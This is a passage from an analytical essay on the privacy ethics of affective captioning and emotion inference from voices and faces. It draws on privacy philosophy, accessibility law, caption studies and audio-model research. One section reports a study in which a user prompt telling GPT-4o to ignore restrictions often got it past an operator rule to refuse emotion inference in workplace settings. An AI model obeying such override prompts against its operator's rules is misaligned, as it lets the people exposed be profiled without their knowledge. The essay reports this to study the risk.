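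2. Waiving a right takes an intentional act. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away.
3. People can intend to reveal something without intending to reveal what others could infer from it.
4. The right to privacy can therefore still cover the inferred fact.
5. Anyone who has reason to think that the person would want this fact kept private should not work it out or pass it on.

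Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to promote medical research. She doesn't know that an expert can tell from it that she has a rare disorder, which she is trying to hide. A researcher called Brian works this out and tells the newspapers. They conclude that Brian violates her right to privacy, even though she published the DNA herself. Similarly, a friend who tells a funny story in a café means to share the story, and perhaps to seem cheerful. If the friend is grieving and a model detects it from their voice, then by the same argument the friend has not given up the right to keep the grief private.

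One objection is that people make such inferences all the time. When a colleague starts to dress differently, everyone guesses that they are in a new relationship. Rumbold and Wilson raise this problem themselves, imagining that Sherlock Holmes meets Annabel at a party and deduces her disorder from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy if he makes any effort to deduce it, which seems harsh.

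Rumbold and Wilson reply that a person often can't help drawing a conclusion, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, although the duty not to spread the conclusion remains. An infringement can also be justified, as when someone tells the family about a sister's job loss so that they can support her. They exempt judgements of character, because whether someone is wise or modest is for others to decide and not a fact the person can keep private. And people need only hold back where they have reason to think the information is private. Rumbold and Wilson would let researchers search tweets for signs of flu, for example, but not for suicidal thoughts.

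The reply about involuntary conclusions works far better as a defence of a hearing friend than of software. A friend who knows the speaker well may hear the grief without trying, but software infers it only because a company built that function and somebody switched it on. The caption reader may not be able to avoid seeing "sad" on the screen, but the provider could have left the tag out. The exemption for character does not help much either, because "short-tempered" is a judgement of character, while "angry" describes how someone feels at the moment. A dashboard's "disengaged" could mean either, and a teacher may first read it as a passing state and later as a lasting trait.

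Mainz rejects the whole approach and defends the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, so he infers that Smith's kidneys are failing, although Smith had not realised that he could. Mainz asks at what point Tom could have wronged Smith, since he obtained both pieces of information legitimately and then only reasoned from them.

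Mainz adds that Rumbold and Wilson's view has strange results. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and that he won't be able to stop himself inferring an owner's politics from the truck. If his neighbour Jones, who keeps his politics private, comes home in one and boasts about it, their view gives Tim some duty to look away and cover his ears. Mainz also disputes the premise that nobody can waive a right unintentionally. If consent depends on what a person communicates, someone can communicate it without meaning to.

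Mainz is persuasive about people's private thoughts, since a friend who hears sadness in a voice does no wrong just by noticing it. His principle gives much less support to the classroom dashboard, because it applies only to information obtained legitimately, and whether a school may film pupils' faces for this purpose is in dispute. He also grants in a footnote that Tom might have obtained Smith's details by deception if Tom had asked for them knowing what he could infer and that Smith neither realised this nor wanted it. The case is similar when a caption reader draws a friend into conversation to read the friend's mood, knowing that the friend is unaware of the tags and would object.

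The principle has a further gap when applied to voices. Mainz argues that a person who waives privacy over some information also waives it over whatever follows from it, because information is "closed under entailment". But the shout across the restaurant makes anger somewhat more likely without entailing it. Mainz says it makes no difference whether an inference is deductive, yet this part of his argument seems to need a deductive one.

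### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that EU data protection law gives people considerable control over the data used in an analysis but very little over the inferences drawn from it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the rights to see, correct and delete data are weaker for inferences, which they call "economy class" personal data. Yet the harm often comes from what an organisation infers and the decisions it then makes. They conclude that if the law exists to protect people's identity, reputation and ability to present themselves to others, it should regulate inferences as well.

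"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a right that would cover inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using such inferences at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for them, why they are relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

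A school that wanted a dashboard would have to say why a child's face is an acceptable source of information about mood, and why a teacher needs that information to teach. It would also need evidence of accuracy on children it had never tested. The near-zero recall for anger and sadness that Yeung and colleagues found in real clinic conversations would weaken its case. The private conversation between two friends probably falls outside the proposal's main concern, which is organisations making important decisions. The proposal applies more naturally to the company that supplies the captions to thousands of people.

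The proposal also suggests a better answer to the objection that everyone infers emotions. In Oxford Internet Institute's *OII researchers call for changes to data protection law*, Mittelstadt says that AI increasingly severs "the link between our behaviours and how others perceive us". People learn from childhood what a sigh conveys to others, and they can hold it back. They have no such experience of what a model will infer from the length of their pauses, so the friend in the café may not be able to anticipate the software's guess as she can another person's.

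### Why feelings may need more protection than other facts

Rumbold and Wilson's argument covers any private fact, including a disorder or a lost job. Mohammad gives reasons to take particular care with emotion. He writes that emotion recognition, like machine translation and web search, is useful despite frequent mistakes, but that emotions are "much more personal, private, and complex". He adds that emotions define who people are in ways other attributes rarely do, and that machines affect people on a scale individuals rarely can.

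Emotions are also harder to keep secret than most facts. Annabel could have protected her secret by not posting her DNA, but a person who wants to hide sadness from a voice model would have to stop speaking or act all day. If there were also a camera in the room, even silence would not be enough. A privacy right that depended on people hiding their feelings perfectly would give them very little protection.

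Mohammad thinks that machines which deal with people need some limited ability to recognise emotion, and he accepts that this will cause some harm. He thinks the setting matters a great deal. He notes that many people would find it inappropriate to base insurance premiums on inferred emotions, while research on how people express gratitude or sadness is often acceptable. He lists education among the especially controversial uses.

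Mohammad is more concerned about systems that act on individuals than about broad trends, because such systems often have little information about the person and rely on group data instead. This worry may apply less to a dashboard that shows only a class average, but he also raises group privacy, which is about systems that sort people by shared characteristics without identifying anyone. If the average for a small class drops after a pupil's parent dies, everyone in the room will know whose feelings lowered it. Rumbold and Wilson leave open whether aggregation removes the problem.

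### When the label is wrong

If the friend who shouted across the restaurant was happy and the caption said "angry", the tag revealed nothing, because there was no anger to reveal. Mainz finds it strange to say that producing a false belief about someone violates their privacy, though he notes that followers of the American legal scholar William Prosser might disagree. On a strict view of privacy as secrecy, the friend's complaint is that the caption misrepresented them, much as a false rumour would.

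Marmor's account makes this less puzzling. If privacy protects people's reasonable control over how they present themselves, falsely labelling a speaker "angry" undermines that control too, perhaps more than a true label would. But almost any insult or lie about a person would then count as an invasion of privacy, and the term would lose its specific meaning. It seems better to treat a false label mainly as a misrepresentation and to consider separately how the software produced it. A burglar who breaks open a safe and finds it empty has still broken in. Similarly, a camera that examines a silent pupil's face for signs of distress is equally intrusive whether its guess is right or wrong.

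The two wrongs also call for different remedies. Someone whose real feeling has come out wants other people to forget it or at least keep it to themselves, while someone with a false label wants it corrected, which can require revealing something private. A pupil whom the dashboard marks as "bored" may have slept badly because of a fight at home. The pupil then has to either tell the teacher about the fight or accept the label. The software had no information about the pupil's home, but its mistake gives the pupil a reason to disclose what happened there.

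## Whether equal access for deaf readers justifies showing a speaker's emotion

When the friend who missed the train says "that's just great", hearing people on the platform notice the flat voice without asking whether the friend minds. A deaf person who reads only the words may take them literally. This difference is the basis of the best defence of affective captions, which has three premises and a conclusion:

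1. Hearing people pick up a speaker's tone without asking permission.
2. Deaf people are entitled to an equivalent of what hearing people get from the same speech.
3. Affective captions supply that equivalent.
4. Therefore, a deaf person who may read captions of someone's words needs no further permission to read captions of their emotions.

The equal-access argument could apply to private conversations, lectures and recorded meetings. It does not justify classroom dashboards, because the teachers who use them can usually hear their pupils. A deaf teacher could use the argument to defend captions of what pupils say, but not a camera that analyses the faces of silent pupils, because a deaf teacher can see those faces as well as a hearing colleague can.

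### What hearing people get without asking

Nobody disputes the first premise, but it doesn't cover everything that emotion captioning does. A hearing listener interprets the sound of a voice. The listener doesn't get the word "sad" in writing, send the voice to a company for analysis or end up with a searchable record of who sounded annoyed. The speaker also knows roughly what other people can hear and can speak more quietly.

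Equal access supports showing deaf readers, at the time, about as much of a speaker's emotion as a hearing person in the same seat would notice. It gives little support to emotion tags that people can look up months after a meeting. If hearing colleagues can replay the recording, a deaf colleague can fairly ask for captions that show tone, but the tags go further because they can give people a list of irritated remarks, which replaying the recording does not.

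Sign language interpreters often convey the emotion in speech as well as the words, as Hassan, Burnett and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring the Design Space of Automatically Generated Emotive Captions*. An interpreter who shows a lecturer's irritation through facial expression and signing doesn't ask the lecturer first, and few lecturers would expect to be asked. This suggests that interpreting someone's tone for a deaf person is not wrong in itself. But the lecturer can see the interpreter, and professional codes require interpreters to keep what they learn confidential. A lecturer may not know that a student is using an app on their phone, or where the app sends the sound.

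### What plain captions cost deaf readers

The second premise matters more if deaf people lose a lot by reading only words. In 2022 de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues interviewed eight deaf and hard-of-hearing people about captioned online meetings with hearing coworkers. A Deaf member of the team ran the interviews, some in American Sign Language (ASL).

One interviewee, Alex, missed a quick change from a casual topic to a serious one and spoke at the wrong moment. Alex's hearing colleagues reacted as though Alex were bad at reading people. Because "the captions seemed serious", another interviewee, Otto, sometimes realised that a remark was a joke only when colleagues asked whether he had understood it. Some interviewees had come to accept that they would never be part of certain conversations, as if this were normal for meetings and not a result of the captions' design.

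These accounts come from eight people, mostly in their twenties, so they can't show how common the problem is. They do show that the loss affects more than enjoyment, because someone who misses the jokes and misjudges the mood may look less capable at work.

Deaf people also disagree about how much sound they want in captions. *CapTune* (2025), a study of captions for sounds other than speech, found that viewers often called such captions critical to following a story and engaging with it emotionally, but differed on what the captions should include. One viewer hated it when captions left out a knock on the door. Another described a profoundly deaf acquaintance who found the caption "[dramatic music]" amusing. Any right to captions that show tone would therefore have to be a right to turn that feature on, since some readers would not want it.

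### Whether disability law covers tone

Disability law supports the second premise in general terms. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to work towards access to information and communications "on an equal basis with others". In the United States, regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require public universities to make communication with disabled people as effective as communication with others. Neither text mentions tone of voice. A deaf student could argue that captions are less effective if they don't show which of a lecturer's remarks are jokes and which are warnings. But a university can generally offer a different aid if it works as well, so even if the student's argument succeeded, the university might provide an interpreter instead of software that labels emotions.

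US law has required captions for new video programming since 2006, according to *Fuzzy Feelings* (de Lacerda Pataca, Patterson and colleagues, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission's quality rules require television captions to match the spoken words and to give nonverbal information that viewers can't see, such as the speaker's identity, music, sound effects and audience reaction. These examples don't include vocal emotion, but the wording leaves room for others.

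The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, define captions as covering speech and the other sounds needed to understand the content. *Fuzzy Feelings* treats tone as part of this non-speech information and gives the example "Alex: [Cheerfully] Hello!" Ubur and colleagues read the standard more narrowly, saying that WCAG and Section 508, the US rule on federal agencies' technology, mostly concern accurate text, synchronisation and navigation. They present emotional expression as a further layer that could meet or exceed existing standards.

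The rules most likely mean that captions should mark tone where the meaning depends on it, as when a film character says the opposite of what they mean. This is a much narrower duty than scoring the emotion in every sentence. The rules apply to broadcasters, universities and publishers, not to a friend in a café, and they don't specify what a speaker must accept so that someone else can have access. The moral case for the second premise is broader than the legal one, and the rest of the argument has to rely on the moral case.

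### Whether affective captions supply the missing tone

The third premise is a factual claim, and researchers have tested parts of it. After the interviews, de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues showed 16 other deaf and hard-of-hearing people eight silent videos of people telling emotional personal stories. Each video had one of four caption styles. Prosody captions used thicker letters for louder words, raised or lowered words to follow the pitch, and widened the gaps between letters in slower words. Emotion captions used red for unpleasant, white for neutral and green for pleasant, with larger letters for higher arousal. The third style combined the first two, and the fourth was plain text. Participants rated their agreement with five statements from 1 to 7, and the table gives the median ratings.

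| Statement | Plain | Prosody | Emotion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's emotions were easy to identify | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Emphasised words were easy to identify | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| I would use these captions in work meetings | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3.5 |
| I would use these captions in personal meetings | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| The captions were easy to read | 7 | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |

Only the emotion captions made emotions seem significantly easier to identify than plain captions did. They were also harder to read, and participants were slightly less keen to use them, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants rated how easy it felt to identify emotions, but the study did not test whether they identified them correctly or whether the captions prevented misunderstandings like Alex's.

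Hassan and colleagues tested three styles of emotive caption on 28 deaf or hard-of-hearing viewers, using clips from news, sport, films and other genres. They found no significant difference between the styles and did not include plain captions for comparison. Viewers were worst at recognising how pleasant the speaker sounded, even when the captions used separate colours for positive and negative. Some may have judged by the pictures instead of the captions, since their ratings for a nature documentary were much more positive than its captions indicated. Eight viewers said emotive captions could be more distracting than standard ones, and Hassan and colleagues concluded that streaming services should offer emotive captions as an option, not the default.

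In a later project, *Caption Royale*, de Lacerda Pataca, Hassan and colleagues (2024) ran three studies with 39 deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in total. The first two used participants' preferences to narrow 72 possible combinations of styles to four. The third measured what readers took from the captions. In it, 18 people watched videos with the four styles or with plain captions, then placed ten-word passages on a grid running from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. The researchers compared these placements with the emotion model's scores.

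Distance correlation rises from 0 towards 1 when passages that the model scores very differently also end up far apart on participants' grids. It reached 0.21 for captions that combined colour with letter thickness and 0.14 for colour with letter size. Plain captions scored 0.07, which was not distinguishable from chance. The two successful styles scored higher the second time people saw them, at 0.32 and 0.23, so readers probably learn to interpret them with practice. All four styles were harder to read than plain text.

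These are weak relationships, and the figure doesn't show their direction. A reader who consistently reversed pleasant and unpleasant would leave the distances between passages unchanged. More importantly, the study's "ground truth" was the model's output, so at best the result shows that some of that output reached the reader. It doesn't show whether the speaker felt the emotion the model assigned, or sounded that way to a hearing person, and the error rates of emotion models on natural speech are a reason to doubt it.

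Using vibration to convey emotion avoids crowding the screen. In the first part of *Fuzzy Feelings*, 14 deaf and hard-of-hearing people wore a device on the wrist while watching short captioned clips. In some clips, the device vibrated more strongly when a model inferred higher arousal. Many participants took stronger vibration to mean a louder voice, and they had no shared idea of what arousal was. One felt a conflict between the words and the vibrations and did not know which to trust.

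In the second part, the researchers dropped the emotion model and used software to turn the pitch, rhythm and other features of an actor's voice directly into five vibration patterns. Participants rated how well each pattern represented anger, happiness, sadness and calm. A pattern of short pulses got a median of 5 out of 7 for anger and 4 for happiness, but 1 for calm, so it evidently conveyed energy better than it distinguished anger from happiness. The researchers did not test whether the vibrations helped anyone understand speech, nor did they compare the two approaches directly.

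### What changed in the lecture experiments

Ubur and colleagues report the largest improvement, using the four caption designs for science teaching from the first section. Their 24 participants, eight of them deaf or hard of hearing, answered 54% of comprehension questions correctly after a lecture clip with traditional captions, and close to 100% with each of the new designs.

Very little of this improvement is evidence for showing emotion. Everyone saw the traditional captions first, so they knew what kind of questions to expect when they saw the new designs. Each design came with a lecture on a different subject, and some lectures may have been easier. The simulated captions also avoided the mistakes of live software. Most importantly, one of the four designs was plain captions next to a video of the lecturer, with no marking of emotion, and its scores were also close to 100%.

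Participants rated captions with highlighted key words and slight movement as the least mentally demanding of the new designs, and the version with emojis as the most frustrating. Some said emojis showed them when the instructor was joking, while others called the emojis "unnecessary fluff".

Ubur, Gracanin and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in a newer experiment, *Speaker-Aware Affective Captioning for Multi-Speaker STEM Talk in Inclusive Classrooms*. They gave 16 deaf, hard-of-hearing and hearing participants two versions of captions for a scripted classroom discussion. Both versions named the speakers, and the fuller one added emotion tags, such as an emoji with the word "Calm", and a button for getting a language model's explanation of the current turn. The software showed a tag only when the emotion model's confidence score was at least 0.4. The median score on a five-question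 quiz was 5 with the fuller version and 4 with the simpler one, and 15 of the 16 participants did as well or better with the fuller version.

The experiment did not test the emotion tags separately from the explanations, but participants' comments suggest that most of the benefit came from the explanations. Fifteen people said the explanations clarified meaning, while four found the tags informative about tone. Most of the discussion was calm, so there was little emotion to tag, but 12 people wanted to keep the tags for livelier conversations.

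*AI-Driven Affective Captioning* (2026), a Virginia Tech dissertation that includes this experiment, ranks the features similarly. Users most consistently valued knowing who was speaking. The dissertation recommends adding emotion only when it is accurate, easy to take in and under the reader's control. A university with a limited budget would probably help deaf students more by getting speakers' names right than by labelling the lecturer's mood.

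The third premise is therefore only partly established. Affective captions make many deaf readers feel that they understand a speaker's emotions better, and some styles convey part of what the model has inferred. But none of these studies directly tested whether the captions give deaf readers an equivalent of what hearing people get from the voice. In such a test, hearing people would judge natural recordings by ear, and deaf people would judge the same recordings with plain or affective captions. The affective captions would be supplying an equivalent if they brought the two groups' answers closer together than plain captions did.

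### Whether the label replaces the reader's judgment

Even an accurate emotion caption might not be equivalent to hearing. A hearing person can consider whether a flat voice means boredom, tiredness or a joke. A deaf person who reads the tag "sad" gets a conclusion without the sound that would let them disagree with it. Equality seems to require giving deaf people material to judge for themselves, which a one-word tag does not provide.

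In their comparison of four caption styles, de Lacerda Pataca and colleagues chose colours and letter sizes over named emotions so that readers could interpret them in context. This helps a little, since fear and anger can look the same and the reader has to decide which fits. But red letters still convey a model's judgment that the speaker sounds unpleasant. The vibrations made directly from the voice leave more for the reader to interpret.

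*Interpretive Caption*, a prototype by Ubur, Adewale and colleagues (2025), marks lines with letter codes and explains the emotion only when the reader moves the pointer over a code. The eight deaf and hard-of-hearing people who tried it liked emotional cues that did not intrude. A reader can judge the emotion first and then check that judgment against the software's. This design wouldn't work for smart glasses or a fast conversation, where nobody has time to hover over a code.

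The objection would also apply to interpreters and professional captioners, who make judgments about tone too, yet few people think they take away deaf people's independence. A better standard would be whether readers know that the tag is an interpretation and have some way to question it.

### Who pays for the mistakes

When a caption wrongly shows a friend as angry, the deaf reader may be hurt or confused, but the friend gets an undeserved reputation and may never see the tag to correct it. Affective captions differ in this way from many other aids. If a hearing aid distorts a voice, the wearer usually notices that the sound is wrong and doesn't blame the speaker.

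A defender can reply that plain captions cause mistakes too. Otto took jokes seriously because the text looked serious, and a colleague may seem cold when only their voice conveys warmth. Deaf people now bear most of the harm from these misunderstandings. It would be unfair to demand that affective captions make no mistakes while ignoring the mistakes people make without them. A fair assessment would compare the two error rates, which the caption studies have not measured.

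A reader who wrongly guesses a speaker's emotion from plain text usually knows it was a guess, but a wrong emotion tag looks like information. Speakers can reduce this problem if they can see the captions. Otto's manager used to check the captions during meetings, say "Oh no, I didn't mean that" and repeat the sentence until the words were right. A speaker could correct an emotion tag in the same way. De Lacerda Pataca and colleagues suggest investigating interfaces that show speakers the emotion sensing as it happens and give them some control over it. That control could not extend to writing their own tags, or readers would see only the mood each speaker wanted to show.

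### Whether a face or a louder word is enough

The case for emotion inference would be weaker if deaf people could get the same information in a less intrusive way. Many already look at faces and body language. Several of the people interviewed in 2022 did this in meetings, but it was hard work. They could miss expressions while reading the captions, which sometimes arrived after the speaker had moved on. Masks and crowded video calls made it harder. One interviewee found hearing people's faces difficult to read on a screen because they looked neutral compared with the faces of Deaf signers.

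In the lecture designs, only about 7% of responses rated the lecturer's video effective at conveying emotion, compared with about a third for the designs with highlighting or emojis. Yet hard-of-hearing participants praised the plain captions beside the video for their clarity. Some people may therefore need only to see the speaker's face, even if it helps others little.

Captions could also show only loudness, pitch and pace, without making any claim about feelings. A friend shouting across a restaurant would then appear loud rather than angry. In the comparison of four styles, captions of this kind did not convey emotion or emphasis significantly better than plain ones, and people were much less willing to use them. The design may explain this, since participants particularly disliked the raised words and uneven letter spacing. A simpler version with bold type for loud words might do better.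 Some interviewees had said beforehand that, at work, emphasis mattered more to them than mood.

The need for emotion inference therefore varies with the setting. It is strongest on a phone call, where the reader cannot see the caller's face, and weaker across a café table. In a well-lit lecture theatre, a university should probably try a large picture of the lecturer and better captions before inferring emotion.

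### What equal access leaves unsettled

Even if affective captions improved until they matched what hearing people pick up, the conclusion of the equal-access argument would still be too broad. The first premise is about what a listener may learn, but the conclusion also covers whatever the software does to produce the emotion tag. A speaker may accept that a deaf friend knows they are irritated but still object to a company analysing their voice on its servers or keeping the result.

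Equal access answers one objection, that deaf readers have no business knowing how a speaker sounded. It also gives some weight to the practical worry that having to ask every speaker for permission would burden deaf people but not hearing people. A phone that analyses speech on the device and shows an emotion tag for a few seconds gives a deaf reader something close to what a hearing friend gets. The further a product departs from that, the less of it equal access can justify.

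Microsoft made a similar distinction in 2022, when it announced that it would stop offering customers software that inferred emotions from faces. Its reasons included privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, and doubts about whether inferences hold across regions and groups of people. Existing customers lost access in June 2023. But Microsoft made an exception for controlled accessibility uses, including its own app Seeing AI, which describes the surroundings to blind people.

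The exception closely resembles captions, because a blind user learns about another person's expression and that person may not know. A large company thought access could justify a use it no longer wanted to sell for general purposes, but that doesn't prove it was right. The science was no more settled for blind users than for anyone else, and a stranger whose smile the app misreads has the same complaint whoever is using it. The best defence of the exception is that a mistaken guess by one person trying to follow a conversation can do less damage than one by an employer scoring hundreds of job applicants. That defence also works for captions in a private conversation, but not for tags that an organisation stores and can consult when it judges its staff.

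### When deaf people are the ones analysed

Software can also analyse deaf people's emotions when they speak, sign or study. In *Inclusive Emotion Technologies* (Chen, Situ and colleagues, 2024), 20 deaf or hard-of-hearing college students and 20 hearing students agreed to let software estimate their emotions from their faces while they watched a 15-minute educational video. They then viewed a dashboard showing their own estimated emotions and the feelings that earlier students had reported.

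The deaf and hard-of-hearing students expressed more concern than the hearing students about accuracy and intrusiveness. One was "scared by the fact that this tool recognizes my face" and said that a deaf person who knew about the software would become alert and act differently. Another worried that the system could reveal their Deaf identity to outsiders. Several doubted that it could read deaf people's expressions properly. In ASL, raised eyebrows can mark a yes-or-no question, so a model trained on hearing people's faces could misread them as surprise.

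The deaf students had mixed views. They agreed more strongly than hearing students that seeing other students' emotions increased their trust in the tool, averaging 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 5.0 for hearing students. But they also agreed more strongly that it decreased their trust, averaging 5.2 compared with 3.3. Interviews partly explained this contradiction. Some deaf students trusted the other students' data because they thought deaf people express feelings honestly on their faces. The researchers had not told them that the data came from 16 hearing students.

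The study concerned faces rather than voices, and students at one university for deaf people can't represent everyone who uses captions. But it shows that a deaf student can consistently want captions that convey a lecturer's tone and refuse a webcam that analyses the student's own feelings. The captions would give the student information that hearing classmates already have, while the lecturer can see the student's face without the webcam.

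## What makes emotion sensing covert, and who must be told

A speaker who doesn't know about an emotion tag can't steady their voice, correct the tag, ask who else will see it or save the conversation for later. Covert sensing takes away these options even if the tag is accurate and the reader means well.

Emotion sensing is covert if its existence, function, use or recipient is hidden from the person sensed, even if the other three are disclosed. A lecturer may not realise that a student's glasses contain a microphone. A lecturer who knows about the microphone may think the glasses only transcribe words, when they also tag emotions. A lecturer who knows about the tags may still not know that the department plans to use them in a teaching review, or that the sound goes to a captioning company.

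Emotion sensing can therefore be covert even when everyone in the room can see the captions. Suppose a town council shows live captions on a screen at a public meeting, in the style that uses red letters for unpleasant emotion. British television subtitles often use colour to distinguish speakers, so a resident who sees her words turn red may assume the colour identifies her as the speaker. She knows that a microphone is on, but she doesn't know that software has inferred her mood. Conversely, a friend who knows that someone's glasses detect tone of voice is not sensed covertly, even if the microphone is well hidden.

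### Covert, unauthorised and unnoticed

Sensing can be unauthorised without being covert. If a lecturer asks the class not to use captions that show tone and a student openly keeps using them, the lecturer knows about the sensing but hasn't consented to it. Giving the lecturer more information wouldn't resolve the objection, because notice is different from consent.

Sensing can also go unnoticed even when nobody hid it. A participant may miss a clear announcement at the start of a meeting because he was looking at his phone. The organiser has done what anyone could reasonably expect, and calling this covert would make almost every notice useless. But an organiser who instead puts the same information in the eleventh paragraph of a privacy policy has not met that expectation. The best test is probably whether a person paying ordinary attention would have found out.

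By that test, sensing can be covert even when nobody intends to deceive. A deaf adult who has used affective captions for months may not think to mention them to a friend. The friend then knows as little as if the adult had kept quiet on purpose, though the adult is less to blame.

### Models that receive the whole voice

Some captioning systems may be able to infer emotion even though nobody has asked them to. Early voice assistants worked as a cascade, in which one model turned speech into text and a language model received only the text. Many newer audio language models work end to end, meaning that the language model receives a representation of the sound itself, including intonation, pauses, laughter and other people's voices. A user who asks for a transcript sees only the words, even though the model has also received these other sounds and vocal cues.

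The position paper *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025; first released in March 2025 as *The Model Hears You*) tested what OpenAI's GPT-4o would do with this extra information. The test used 174 recordings of actors speaking emotionally neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The researchers instructed the model to name the emotion but to refuse if the request concerned a workplace or a school. A user message then described the recording as a client talking to a paralegal and told the model to ignore any restrictions.

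In the paralegal test, GPT-4o should have refused every time, but it refused for only 43.1% of the clips. When it answered, it correctly identified 84.6% of the happy voices and 48.3% of the angry ones. Its result for anger was no better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options, though it did call happy voices happy more often than it called angry voices happy. In a second test, about a secretary's recording from a meeting, it refused 86.8% of the time, which left only about 23 answers. When the researchers repeated the paralegal test with written transcripts instead of sound, it always refused.

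These results are stronger evidence of how unreliable the refusals were than of how well GPT-4o recognised emotion. The speech was acted, the user pushed the model to break its rule, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to ordinary use because it didn't ask about the voice. GPT-4o heard the same sentence in 43 synthetic voices and decided each time whether to promote a construction worker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. A cascade would have given the language model identical text each time. The effect did not appear in every test, since GPT-4o judged all 43 voices confident when asked about a student's presentation. But if a voice can change a promotion decision when nobody asked about the voice, it could also lead a model to describe someone as "frustrated" in a meeting summary when nobody requested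 emotion inference.

He and colleagues propose applying the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the microphone. A developer would first ask whether the language model needs sound and, if so, how much. A language model that tidies up or summarises plain captions can work from a transcript. Affective captions need pitch, loudness and rhythm, but don't need to reveal who is speaking.

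Simple prompts got past GPT-4o's refusals, which is the paper's answer to the objection that it would be simpler to train models to refuse improper requests. The first half of the proposal is easy to carry out because cascades already exist, but giving a model only part of a voice is still a research problem. Work on voice anonymisation may help, though it doesn't always aim to hide emotions. The 2024 research competition described in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) required entrants to conceal a speaker's identity but preserve their emotional state, partly so that call centres could use outside companies to analyse speech. That would suit affective captions quite well, but it wouldn't help a friend who wants the captions to show only words.

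### What voice models did with emotion in 2026

Some developers now train models to recognise emotion as part of learning to transcribe. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) describes a model that learns to label each stretch of speech with the speaker's gender, emotion, language and identity before writing the words. An app built on such a model could display the words and discard the labels, and neither the speaker nor the caption reader would know that the labels had existed.

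Even without such training, emotion often remains readable inside a model. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, trained simple classifiers on the signal that the audio component passes to the language model in each of four open audio models. In three of them, the classifiers identified the emotion in 69% to 92% of acted clips, depending on the collection of recordings. No prompt was involved, so the emotion was readable regardless of what a user might later ask. The fourth model, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, lost most of this information when the words gave no clue to the emotion. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that classifiers could recognise speaking style with about 82% to 85% accuracy inside four audio models, although the models made much less use of speaking style in their answers.

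Whether a model reports an emotion depends heavily on how strong the emotion is. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) asked eight models to ignore the words and label each voice "neutral" or "frustrated". In some clips, actors spoke neutral sentences with strong anger. In others, synthetic voices spoke neutral sentences with mild frustration. The table shows how often each model chose "frustrated".

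| Model | Strong acted anger | Mild frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.7% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75.0% | 1.1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 94.8% | 1.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 100.0% | 0.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 72.6% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 96.9% | 3.1% |

Human listeners heard excerpts from the synthetic clips and called 56% of the mildly frustrated voices frustrated, along with 25% of the neutral ones. The models almost never used that label. Luo and colleagues also examined the internal signals of the two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio. Given a neutral and a frustrated version of the same sentence, a simple classifier could use those signals to pick the frustrated one 67% and 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A model that answers "neutral" may therefore still contain evidence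 of frustration that a developer could extract. For now, though, these models' labels are less likely to expose a mildly annoyed speaker than one who shouts.

Few tests measure whether models refuse to infer emotion. Seven of the eight models labelled at least 72.6% of the acted anger, so they can't have refused often. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also asked several models directly about emotion. Gemini 3 Pro was right 64.3% of the time and GPT-4o-Audio 26.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. In a related task, an angry voice asked an innocent question, such as how to use a newly sharpened kitchen knife. Gemini 3 Pro mentioned the anger in only 16.3% of its replies, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. A speaker therefore can't tell from an ordinary reply whether a model has recognised their mood.

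*VoxSafeBench* measures refusals to guess five other private traits from a voice: education, health, income, social status and weight. Gemini 3 Pro refused 4.3% of these requests and GPT-4o-Audio 44.7%. The recordings came from an earlier test, *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which covered 13 models and found that most of the open ones hardly ever refused. Neither benchmark counts refusals to infer emotion, so the GPT-4o experiments are still the most direct evidence on that. A school or company would be unwise to rely on a model's refusal as its safeguard.

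### The duty to inform in Article 50(3)

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required deployers of emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to a system that it is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets this duty. On its web page about the guidelines, the Commission says one reason for the rules is that people increasingly encounter emotion recognition "without their knowledge", but it gives no figures.

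Suppose a housing association holds a video call with its tenants using captions that include emotion tags. The association is the deployer because it decides whether and why to use the system, even if another company runs the software. The employee who starts the call isn't a separate deployer. The association must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children. This probably covers a tenant's daughter who speaks in the background if the software analyses her voice, although the association may not know she is there. The duty still applies if the software analyses a recording afterwards.

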